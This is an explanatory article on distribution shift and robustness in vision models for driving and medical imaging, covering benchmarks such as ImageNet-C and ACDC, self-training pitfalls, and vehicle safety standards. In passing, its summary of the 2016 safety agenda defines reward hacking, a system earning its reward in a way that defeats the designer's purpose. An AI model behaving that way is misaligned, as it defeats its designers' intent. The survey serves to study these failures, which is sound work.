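# Vision Robustness Research in Autonomous Driving, Medical Imaging and Remote Sensing

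## Distribution shift, and how image robustness became an AI safety topic

Computer vision is the part of machine learning that interprets images, such as by judging whether a pedestrian stands in front of a car, whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, or which pixels of a satellite photograph are farmland. A vision model is robust when it stays accurate on images unlike the ones used to build it, and many models are not robust. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists known failures, including driving systems that struggle when the light or weather changes and medical systems trained on one hospital's data that do badly at other hospitals. Researchers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. From about 2016 to 2021, distribution shift also appeared regularly on the agendas of AI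 safety, the field that tries to find and prevent unintended behaviour in AI systems.

### What a test score measures

An image classifier is a mathematical function that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Developers train it on images that people have already labelled. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the classifier's many internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the loss, one batch of images at a time. A small loss on the training images does not by itself show that the classifier will work on new ones. A program that simply stored the training images with their labels would score perfectly on those images but could only guess at a new one.

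Developers therefore set aside a test set of labelled images that play no part in training, and measure the share that the finished model gets wrong. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this share as an estimate of the model's error rate over the whole population of images from which the test set is a random sample. With n test images, the standard error of the estimate is at most √(0.25/n), which is one percentage point for 2,500 images. With 10,000 images, the measured error falls within one point of the true error about 95% of the time. The estimate gets worse if developers try many models on the same test set and keep the best one, since part of that model's lead is then luck.

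All of this applies only to the population the test set was drawn from. A larger test set reduces uncertainty about that population but gives no information about any other. The same textbook describes a company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars and, because labelled photographs are expensive, added synthetic scenes from a game-rendering engine to its training data. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but was useless in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

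Accuracy can also fall without any such mistake, because the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a model labels 95% of images correctly in clear weather and 60% in fog. If 2% of the images in a test set show fog, its accuracy is 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 60 = 94.3%. On a coast where 20% of images are foggy, its accuracy is 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 60 = 88%. The error rate roughly doubles, from 5.7% to 12%, even though the model's parameters and its accuracy in each condition are unchanged.

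If the test set holds 10,000 images, the standard error of the 94.3% is about 0.23 points. The coastal figure is therefore about 27 standard errors away from that score, even though the score was sound for its own population. The test set also gives a poor estimate of accuracy in fog, which matters most on the coast. Only 200 of its images show fog, so the standard error of the 60% is about 3.5 points.

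### Covariate, label and concept shift

Images x and their labels y follow a distribution p in the training data and a distribution q in use. Any joint distribution can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x) = p(y)p(x|y), and the usual types of shift differ in which factor changes between p and q. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) describes them this way.

Covariate shift means the inputs change while the rule linking input to label stays the same, so p(x) ≠ q(x) but p(y|x) = q(y|x). The fog example fits because fog changes how a photograph of a lorry looks but not its correct label.

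Label shift means that the classes become more or less frequent while each class still looks the same (p(y) ≠ q(y) and p(x|y) = q(x|y)). A pneumonia detector faces label shift when it moves from a screening clinic, where 2% of patients have pneumonia, to an emergency ward, where 20% do. Suppose it detects 90% of the patients with pneumonia and clears 90% of those without it in both places. About 16% of its alarms are correct in the clinic, compared with about 69% in the ward.

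Under concept shift, the distribution of images stays the same but the relationship between images and labels changes (p(x) = q(x) and p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x)). For example, if a medical body tightens its definition of a disease, a scan that counted as positive last year can count as negative this year. Xiao and Snoek add a fourth type, conditional shift, in which class frequencies stay the same but the appearance of a class changes. This happens when a map-making model is moved to a country with the same share of buildings but different roofs.

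The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Covariate shift has an old statistical correction, importance weighting, which gives each labelled example the weight q(x)/p(x). In the fog example, every foggy test image gets the weight 0.20/0.02 = 10 and every clear one 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. The weighted test set then gives the correct figure for the coast, 88%, provided that fog on the coast looks like fog in the test set. The estimate is less precise, because two hundred images now carry a fifth of the total weight, and the standard error rises from 0.23 to about 0.7 points. If the test set had contained no fog, the method would fail, because p(x) would be zero for foggy images and there would be none to reweight.

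Label shift has a simpler remedy that needs no labels from the new site. The pneumonia detector flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it flags 26% of patients in a new ward, the share of ill patients π must satisfy 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.26, which gives π = 0.2. Developers can then reweight the training examples to match that share. For concept shift, *Dive into Deep Learning* mainly suggests collecting new labels and training further, and notes that most concepts drift slowly in practice.

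Each correction assumes that a particular factor has stayed the same, and for covariate shift, unlabelled images cannot confirm this. If the correct label for every cat image became "dog" but the images stayed the same, inspecting them would not reveal the change. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) regarded this as a safety problem in its own right in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, since an assumption nobody can test may fail without anyone noticing.

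Real changes rarely involve only one type of shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) notes that several shifts can happen at once, and that the literature still uses competing names for them despite a 2012 attempt to standardise the vocabulary. It uses "data drift" for any change in the joint distribution over time, while other researchers restrict the term to changes in the inputs. The mathematical definitions are not quite settled either. If an image from the new domain has no counterpart in the old one, p(y|x) is undefined for it in the old domain, so the claim that the rule "has not changed" has no clear meaning. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tries to fix this with definitions based on optimal transport, which pairs points of one distribution with points of another at the lowest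 total cost. These definitions compare the labels of paired images, which need not be identical.

### Accidents and attacks

The changes described so far are unintentional, whereas an adversarial attack is a change to an input that an attacker computes to make a particular model fail. The change is often too small for a person to see. Both topics are called robustness, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) complained in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that many papers had come to use the word only for robustness to adversarial attacks.

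*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* defines corruption robustness and adversarial robustness separately. Let f be the classifier, x an image with correct label y, and C a collection of corruptions such as fog, blur and sensor noise, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs. Corruption robustness is the expected accuracy over that collection, E over c in C of P(f(c(x)) = y). Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy an opponent can force with a change δ that is tailored to the classifier and below some small size b, or min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y).

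A car maker deciding whether to allow automated driving in rain needs to know its vision system's average performance in each condition, while a company using face recognition to keep out intruders needs to know the worst-case performance. The two are loosely related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence made a classifier noticeably more robust to ordinary disturbances, even though attackers had already learned to bypass the defence.

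### What data a method may use, and when

Researchers who want a model to keep working under distribution shift usually speak of domains, meaning sets of images with a common origin, such as one hospital's scanner, one city or one kind of weather. Three families of methods differ in what data from the new domain they are allowed to use before the model is applied there.

| Setting | Available in training | Use of new-domain images after deployment |
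|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Labelled images from old domains, unlabelled images from the new one | Prediction only |
| Domain generalization | Labelled images from old domains, usually several, and none from the new one | Prediction only |
| Test-time adaptation | Labelled images from old domains only | Prediction, and changes to the model while it runs |

Domain adaptation suits a hospital that can provide a few thousand unlabelled scans before it installs a product, but it doesn't help with a domain that nobody foresaw. Domain generalization is meant for unforeseen domains. It usually looks for features that predict the label equally well in every training domain, in the hope that they will also do so in the next. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model as new images arrive. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the strictest version, which uses only the trained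 model and the unlabelled stream. Because test-time adaptation changes the model's parameters after validation, it gives up the locked model that the other two methods keep.

Results in domain generalization give reason for caution about claimed improvements. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed with nine algorithms and seven datasets and trained 45,900 networks on it, holding out one domain at a time for testing. Ordinary training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average error, matched or beat the specialised methods when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned them all with equal care. On PACS, a dataset whose domains include photographs and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the best earlier result they cite.

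Tuning is part of the explanation. Every method has settings to choose, and a researcher who chooses them by accuracy on the hidden domain has used data that the method was supposed to do without. Many earlier papers did not report how the settings were chosen. The paper opens with examples from cars and hospitals, but none of its seven datasets comes from either, so its conclusions about specialised methods apply to those fields only by analogy.

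### From an accident agenda to an image benchmark

With *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wanted to shift discussion of AI accidents from speculation about superintelligent machines to experiments on existing systems. They listed five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose), oversight that takes too much time or money to apply often, unsafe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift. They illustrated each with a fictional cleaning robot, which in the case of distributional shift applies what it learned on a factory floor to an office.

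Amodei and colleagues wanted a model trained on one distribution and run on another to often perform well, and to give some sign when it performs badly so that the system can act conservatively or call a human. They emphasized the second goal. A classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for review, and an automatic safety check that relies on a vision model, such as a check that a route is clear, may fail silently when it is needed. They also described most machine learning systems as having a contract that guarantees good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that is hard to check and seldom holds.

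Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a speech recogniser would have to stay well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, and they mentioned computer vision as one possible further test. Their argument was not specific to images. Image robustness became a standard topic in large part because researchers gained a way to measure it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and its 50,000 validation images were already the common benchmark for image classifiers. They used algorithms to corrupt those images in fifteen ways: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five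 levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Researchers were meant to train on ordinary images and test on the corrupted ones, because earlier work had found that a network tuned on one type of blur performed poorly on others.

The score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For a classifier f and a corruption c, add up the error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network that serves as the baseline:

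CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard corruptions from outweighing easy ones. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the fifteen corruptions, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE | CE for fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100 |
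| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 75 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 78 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 66 |

ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images and about 77% as many on damaged ones. A second measure, relative mCE, subtracts a network's clean error from its error on damaged images to show how much accuracy it loses. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative mCE between AlexNet and the ResNets. Years of progress on the clean benchmark had improved accuracy, but damaged images still reduced it by about as much as before.

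ImageNet-C gave the field a score that anyone could compute in an afternoon. However, the mCE weights all fifteen corruptions equally, whereas the formula for corruption robustness weights each by its frequency. The 2% and 20% in the coastal example therefore don't affect the score. The benchmark's fog is also computer-generated and laid over images such as holiday snaps and product photographs, which differ from what a windscreen camera records at 100 km/h. Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C as a means of choosing classifiers for safety-critical applications, but a good mCE is at most indirect evidence that a given car or scanner will cope with the conditions it meets.

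Two years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) set out a new agenda. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had also co-written the 2016 one. The new agenda's four headings are robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue what people value) and systemic safety, which covers hazards in a model's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the 2021 agenda as broader, because the 2016 list kept mostly to alignment and robustness.

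The 2021 agenda divides robustness into rare natural events and adversaries, following the distinction Hendrycks and Dietterich had drawn. Its main example of a rare event is an unusual stop sign, which may be tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel. Drivers should sometimes ignore a stop sign, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that models trained on petabytes of driving data still failed in such scenes. They asked for benchmarks with harsher shifts than the existing ones. As part of monitoring, they also asked for detectors that warn an operator of unfamiliar inputs without raising so many false alarms that the operator ignores them.

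They saw road traffic as only a preview of harder environments to come. Unlike a car maker, they were interested in the stop sign as an example of a general weakness, and a fix that worked only for stop signs would be of little use to them. They also argued against leaving the matter to industry, because companies have an incentive to make systems partly robust but little incentive to prepare for events outside their experience.

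### Safety research or reliability engineering

Even then, natural distribution shift was only loosely tied to AI safety. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) included robustness as one of its areas but left "distributional shift" out of its search terms because the term is used so widely in machine learning. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a recent narrowing of the field toward existential risk from advanced AI and compares work on classifier robustness to reliability engineering. However, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still matches specific causes of shift to specific safety problems.

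Reliability engineering here means work to make a particular deployed system perform as specified in the conditions it will meet. Frontier AI safety means research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable AI systems. The question is whether robustness research on cars, medical images and satellite maps has continued since 2021 mainly as reliability engineering, or has kept a working connection to the safety agendas that once included it.

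The research would look more like reliability engineering if it started from a named product and its stated conditions, and measured success in that product's terms, such as missed pedestrians or missed tumours. Its results would end up in technical standards, regulatory filings and recalls. If a system failed in fog, the engineers would gather foggy data or forbid its use in fog, and would not much care whether the remedy worked on anything else.

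If this research were actively connected to AI safety, there would be other signs. Researchers would choose problems because they were on the 2016 or 2021 agenda, or AI safety organisations would fund and staff the work. Researchers would test whether a remedy that works on road scenes also works on scans, or on systems more capable than an image classifier. They would also spend much of their effort on silent failure, where a model is wrong and nothing in its output shows it. This last sign is weaker than the others, because engineers protecting a product also have reasons to study silent failure.

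A third possibility is that the research improves scores on public datasets but contributes to neither a product nor a safety agenda. Papers of all three kinds use the words "safety-critical" in their introductions, so the phrase does not show which kind a paper is. Better evidence is what the researchers measured, where the images came from, and who changed a system because of the result.

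## Road scenes in fog, rain, snow and night

A car that steers by camera has to distinguish the road from the pavement, and both from the people on them. One way to do this is semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image as, for example, "road", "car" or "sky". Annotators have labelled thousands of street photographs for this purpose, but most of the photographs show clear days, so a model trained on them faces covariate shift in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

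### Cityscapes and ACDC

Most researchers take their labelled clear-weather images from Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes with 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Its labels cover 19 classes, such as road, building, rider and traffic light. Labelled images of bad weather were scarce for a long time. BDD100K, another driving dataset, has 10,000 images for segmentation, but only 345 of them show night. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) reports severe errors in BDD100K's bad-weather labels.

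The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) has 4,006 images of road scenes, with 1,000 each for fog, rain and snow and 1,006 for night. To collect them, researchers drove around Switzerland for several days with a GoPro camera at the windscreen. They recorded each trip under only one of the four conditions and kept only the stretches where that condition was strong. They also drove every route in clear daylight and used GPS positions to pair each adverse-condition image with a clear one of the same place. The dataset is split into 1,600 images for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing, and no location appears in more than one group. The test labels are not public, so researchers submit their predictions to a server that scores them.

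The clear images help with labelling, because in dense fog an annotator may not be able to tell whether a grey patch is a building or a tree. ACDC annotators first label the bad-weather image alone and leave blank any pixel they are unsure about. They then consult the clear image of the same place and the video around the frame, and fill in or correct labels. Pixels that are still unclear stay blank and are not used in training or scoring. The dataset also includes a mask of the pixels whose label changed between the two passes, which a person could not read reliably from the bad-weather image alone. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for the whole set. Toyota Motor Europe funded the project.

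The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. The score for a single class is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to that class, divided by the number assigned to it by the model, the true labels or both. If an image has 1,000 pedestrian pixels and the model marks 900, of which 700 are right, the score is 700 / (1,000 + 900 − 700), or 58%. The mIoU is the average over the 19 classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every class has equal weight, so a one-point gain on bicycles counts as much as a one-point gain on road.

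HRNet, a strong network of the time, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes. When Sakaridis and colleagues ran the Cityscapes-trained network on the ACDC test images, it scored 35.3 overall and 20.6 at night. It scored 75.0 after training on ACDC's own labels, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar images and only a small part from information that the weather had destroyed.

The errors depend on the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues trained another network, DeepLabv3+, separately for each condition. Its road and pavement scores were lowest in snow, which makes the two look alike. It scored 53.5 for people in fog and 78.2 in snow, probably because fog hides small, distant figures. At night, it scored 8.3 for trucks.

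They also tested whether the networks gave any sign of being wrong, which the 2016 safety agenda had emphasized, using a variant of mIoU that rewards low confidence on the pixels in the mask and penalizes it elsewhere. DeepLabv3+ scored 70.0 when treated as certain about every pixel and 67.8 when its own output probabilities were used as its confidence, so on this measure the probabilities were worse than no warning. Perfect knowledge of the mask would have given 73.3, with the largest gain at night, from 59.2 to 67.1.

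### Self-training, and how it can go wrong

Self-training, the dominant method of domain adaptation for segmentation, depends on those same output probabilities. It uses two copies of one network, the teacher and the student. In the simplest form, each training step takes one Cityscapes image x_S with labels y_S and one unlabelled ACDC image x_T.

1. The teacher computes a probability for each of the 19 classes at every pixel of x_T. The most probable class becomes the pixel's pseudo-label ŷ_T.
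2. The training program computes q, the share of pixels whose highest probability exceeds a threshold τ.
3. The student processes both images, and the program computes the loss L = H(student(x_S), y_S) + q · H(student(x_T), ŷ_T). Here H is the cross-entropy, the average over pixels of −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives to the pixel's label.
4. Gradient descent changes the student's weights to lower L.
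5. The teacher's weights move a little towards the student's: θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student, with α typically 0.999.

Some versions discard every pixel below the threshold. DAFormer, a widely copied 2022 method, and its successors instead keep all the pseudo-labels and use q to give them less weight in doubtful images. The moving average in step 5 makes the teacher a blend of many past students, so its labels change more slowly than those of any single student.

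The second term of the loss contains no true labels, so it can reinforce the teacher's mistakes. Suppose snow covers a pavement and the teacher gives "road" a probability of 0.97 there. A student that correctly gives "pavement" 0.9 and "road" 0.1 has a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.3 on that pixel, while one that wrongly gives "road" 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. Gradient descent therefore pushes the student towards the mistake, and the teacher's weights move towards the student's. After 1,000 steps the teacher's original weights make up 0.999^1000, or 37%, of its current ones. As both networks assign higher probabilities to the wrong class, more pixels pass the threshold, q rises, and the pseudo-labels gain weight in the loss. The labelled Cityscapes images can't correct the error, because they show no snow-covered pavements.

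In the first tests on ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight adaptation methods on a network that scored 38.0 without adaptation, and six of them lowered its score. CRST, a self-training method, lowered it to 32.8. Its score for trucks fell from 29.8 to 3.7, for buses from 33.3 to 6.6 and for bicycles from 35.8 to 8.6. The experiment did not isolate the cause. The best method, which alters the frequency content of the images, reached 45.7, while ordinary training on 100 labelled ACDC images reached 47.1.

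Later methods added safeguards. DACS pastes regions of labelled images, with their true labels, into the unlabelled ones. DAFormer samples training images with rare classes more often and penalises the student for drifting from its pretrained features. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, adapted a network from images of the video game GTA5 to Cityscapes. Without adaptation it scored 71.8. A simple version of self-training, which labels the new images once and trains a new network on them, scored 73.6. A modern version with a moving-average teacher and several safeguards scored 79.8.

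Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026) point out in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that relying on high-confidence pseudo-labels limits training to part of the new domain. The pixels that a strict threshold excludes tend to be the difficult ones the method was meant to handle.

### From DAFormer to frozen backbones

Between 2022 and 2023, the best scores for adaptation from Cityscapes to ACDC came from work by Lukas Hoyer, Dengxin Dai and Luc Van Gool, the last two of whom had also built ACDC. Their DAFormer replaced older convolutional networks with a transformer and scored 55.4. Their HRDA, which combines a wide low-resolution view of the scene with a narrower high-resolution one, scored 68.0. Road, sky and traffic lights each improved by about 30 points or more, and these three classes account for roughly 5 of the 12.6 points gained. MIC (2022), written with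 Haoran Wang, scored 70.4. It hides patches of the unlabelled image and trains the student network to predict the teacher network's labels for the whole image, so the student has to label the hidden parts from their surroundings.

By 2025 the best adaptation method of this line had reached 73.8, but an approach based on vision foundation models had already passed it. A vision foundation model is a large network trained once on a huge collection of images and then reused for many tasks. Meta's DINOv2, for example, learned from 142 million unlabeled images. Developers use such a network as the backbone, attach a small segmentation module to it, and train the module on Cityscapes.

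*Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the backbone's weights frozen and inserts a small set of trainable vectors, called tokens, between its layers. The method compares each layer's output with the tokens to compute a correction, which it adds to the output before the next layer. For the large DINOv2 model, this means training about 3 million parameters alongside 304 million frozen ones. On the ACDC validation images, a network with a DINOv2 backbone scored 68.9 when the whole backbone was retrained on Cityscapes and 71.5 when the backbone was completely frozen. Adding the tokens raised the score to 71.9.

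Freezing the backbone can lower the score. CLIP, a backbone trained on pairs of images and captions, scored 56.0 when frozen and 63.2 when fully retrained. The choice of backbone mattered more than the tokens did.

The Rein network scored 77.6 on the ACDC test images without training on any ACDC images. The table compares it with HGFormer, a 2023 domain generalization method that predates this use of foundation models, and with the two versions of HRNet. The HRNet rows come from Sakaridis and colleagues and the others from Wei and colleagues. The score in the last column is computed from the pixels of all conditions together, so it is not the average of the other four.

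| Network | ACDC images used in training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | none | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HGFormer | none | 69.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 67.2 |
| Rein | none | 76.4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| HRNet | 1,600 with labels | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

In every condition, Rein beats the 2021 network trained on ACDC's own labels. "None" needs a qualification, though, because the web images used to train a foundation model probably include some foggy and dark streets, even if, as Wei and colleagues argue, such scenes are underrepresented. This makes it very hard to verify that a test with such a backbone is domain generalization in the strict sense.

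### Is adaptation still worth the trouble?

Wei and colleagues also adapted their networks by self-training on unlabelled ACDC images. The best result, 78.4, was 8 points above MIC but only 0.8 above the 77.6 reached without adaptation, so nearly all of the advantage over MIC existed before adaptation.

A later result is similar. *ICM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from MIC and replaces its backbone with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It also copies patches that the teacher model labels with high confidence over low-confidence patches of the same class, such as clear road over snowy road, and requires the prediction to stay the same. The full system scored 75.7, 1.3 to 2 points more than MIC with the new backbone. The backbone therefore accounts for more than 3 of the 5.3 points between the original MIC and ICM.

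Li and colleagues call their result a new state of the art, but they leave out the 78.4 that Wei and colleagues had reported a year earlier. Their system had a higher mean than the previous best method in their table because it did better on classes such as wall, rider and person, but it scored lower on sky (77.4 against 95.6) and road (90.2 against 94.5). When they repeated smaller experiments three times, the standard deviation was typically 0.6 or 0.7, so a difference of 0.8 between two systems is weak evidence that one is better.

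Englert and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology compared a DINOv2 network with and without adaptation to Cityscapes while varying the labelled training data.

| Labelled training data | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game dataset | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| One real dataset | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
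| Three real datasets, ACDC among them | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Adaptation adds less as the labelled data become more varied. *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, had found the benefit marginal for large models transferred between real datasets. Englert and colleagues conclude that adaptation is not key to automated driving, since car makers can usually afford varied data and some labels for each new place.

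The researchers do report a result that favours keeping adaptation. Swapping one of the three synthetic datasets for another lowered the unadapted network's score by 3.8 points to 75.9, and adapting the network to a varied set of unlabelled real images raised it to 82.2. Developers rarely know in advance which training set will be a bad one, so adaptation can protect them against a poor choice.

Cityscapes is a clear-weather target, so these experiments do not settle the question for fog or darkness. The best evidence on weather is the 0.8-point gain on ACDC, which agrees with the Eindhoven result.

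### Why night is different

Night remains the weakest condition even for the best networks. In the table of ACDC results, night scores trail fog scores by 17 points for HGFormer and 6 for Rein, so foundation models have closed much of the gap. Networks without such a backbone still do badly at night. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a 2026 survey, reports scores of 69.2 in fog and 40.3 at night for a transformer trained on Cityscapes. In the same survey, methods that adapt during driving (covered in a later section) reach at most 44.2 at night.

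*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) subtracted clear images from damaged ones and measured how similar the damage was across the colour channels. The correlation was above 0.8 for fog, rain and snow but about 0.5 for night. The paper's correction method turns whole channels up or down, so it suits the first three conditions better than night.

Adaptation seems to help least where the remaining gap is widest. Li and colleagues' gains came mainly from fog and snow, and they suspect their method is less effective in severe darkness, where sky and vegetation look alike. Large backbones help more. On Dark Zurich, a set of night-time street images, Wei and colleagues reached 71.5 on the test images, against 60.2 for MIC. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026), a method built on the older HRDA, scored 52.8 on the dataset's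 smaller, separate validation set.

Night images may also be the best use of a limited labelling budget. Sakaridis and colleagues found that a network trained on ACDC's night images scored 58.5 in fog, while one trained on its fog images scored 40.7 at night.

### What fits in a car

The large DINOv2 backbone has 304 million parameters and the giant version 1.14 billion. A computer in a car must process many images per second on limited power. Leta and colleagues, at the University of Cyprus, note that recent adaptation methods for bad weather use backbones of more than 85 million parameters, with no reported speeds on such hardware.

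In one approach, a small network is trained with the extra task of reconstructing the clear image from a foggy one, and its features feed into an ordinary fast segmentation network. The part that produces the reconstruction is removed after training. The system has between 5 and 40 million parameters and runs in real time on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. One version, fine-tuned on ACDC's labels, scored 75.07 on the test server, about the same as the much larger HRNet's 75.0.

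LiDSeg is closer to reliability engineering than most of this literature, since it starts from a hardware limit and accepts the need for labelled data to meet it. However, it still reports an average over 19 classes on a public dataset. A road-vehicle safety standard covers the hazards of a particular vehicle in stated conditions, and an engineer cannot tell from a score of 75 how often the system misses a pedestrian at 40 metres in rain.

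### Simulated damage and the competitions

Researchers simulate fog because moving traffic makes it almost impossible to photograph the same moment in both clear and foggy conditions. Foggy Cityscapes adds fog to Cityscapes images with a standard optical model, in which a point at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its original light and the colour of the fog replaces the rest. At the densest setting, β = 0.02 per metre, a car 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. The score of DDRNet, a fast segmentation network, falls from 77.8 to 56.1 at this setting. Leta and colleagues cut the loss to between 2.5 and 2.8 points.

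Cityscapes-C applies ImageNet-C-style corruptions to Cityscapes. At the highest severity, Wei and colleagues report nearly equal averages for Rein (60.0) and HGFormer (59.4). Rein did better on fog and every kind of blur, but it scored 6.2 against HGFormer's 27.2 under Gaussian noise and 13.1 against 32.9 under shot noise. A backbone that handles real snow and darkness can thus fail almost completely on noisy images. Rein also scored higher on simulated fog in Cityscapes-C (79.5) than on real fog in ACDC (76.4), though the two datasets also differ in location and camera.

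An autonomous car must also estimate how far away things are. A 3D object detector uses several cameras or lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses, to place a box measured in metres around each vehicle or person. Darkness degrades camera images but does not affect lidar, which supplies its own light. Fog droplets and snowflakes scatter the laser pulses and leave missing or false points. Benchmarks for 3D detection therefore have to simulate damage to each sensor, including its complete loss, as well as degraded images.

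Competitions have taken up these problems. The 2024 RoboDrive Challenge, which had the motto "Drive Anytime Anywhere in Any Condition", involved twelve organisers and dozens of participants, listed in *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Its successor in spirit, the RoboSense Challenge, ran alongside the robotics conference IROS 2025. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) describes five tracks, which extend beyond road driving. Three cover answering questions about driving scenes in words, sensor placement, and 3D detection across different robot platforms. The other two cover drones and robots that move among people.

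The BRAVO challenge of 2024, part of a workshop on uncertainty in computer vision, came closest to the old safety agendas. In its first track, competitors could train only on Cityscapes. Tommie Kerssies, Daan de Geus and Gijs Dubbelman of the Eindhoven group write in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) that the test images included real photographs of objects seldom found on roads, images from ACDC, and Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops, lens flare, strange objects or replaced backgrounds.

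*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu et al., 2024) ranks entries by the harmonic mean of two scores, one for segmentation quality and one for how well the entry flagged unfamiliar objects. The harmonic mean penalizes a network that segments accurately but fails to flag unfamiliar objects. One entry scored 66.3 for segmentation and 22.5 for unfamiliar objects, which gave it an index of 33.6, where an ordinary average would have given 44.4. The leading entry, built on DINOv2, scored 69.8 and 88.1, for an index of 77.9. Results were no better in a second track that allowed more training data.

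## The road vehicle standards ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Before a carmaker releases a vehicle, its engineers have to show that the whole vehicle, including its camera, software, brakes and any supervising driver, is acceptably safe in the conditions they have specified. A segmentation score alone cannot show this. Engineers mostly use standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic faults, ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous even when nothing in them has failed, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to machine learning.

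### Why ISO 26262 misses a pedestrian in fog

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction may come from a random hardware failure, such as a faulty memory cell, or a systematic fault, such as a programming error. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how severe the likely injuries are (severity, S0 to S3), how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard the event is to control (controllability, C0 to C3).

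The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, which sets how strict the development process must be. The level comes from a lookup table, which is equivalent to adding the ratings when all three are above zero. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is rated QM, for "quality management", and needs only ordinary quality control.

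A camera network can fail to detect a pedestrian in fog even when every chip works and the code runs as written. A self-test would find no fault, and a second computer running the same network would miss the same pedestrian. In the introduction to the later standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), ISO explains that the ISO 26262 series assumes the specified function is safe and guards against departures from it, but the car in this example has not departed from its function.

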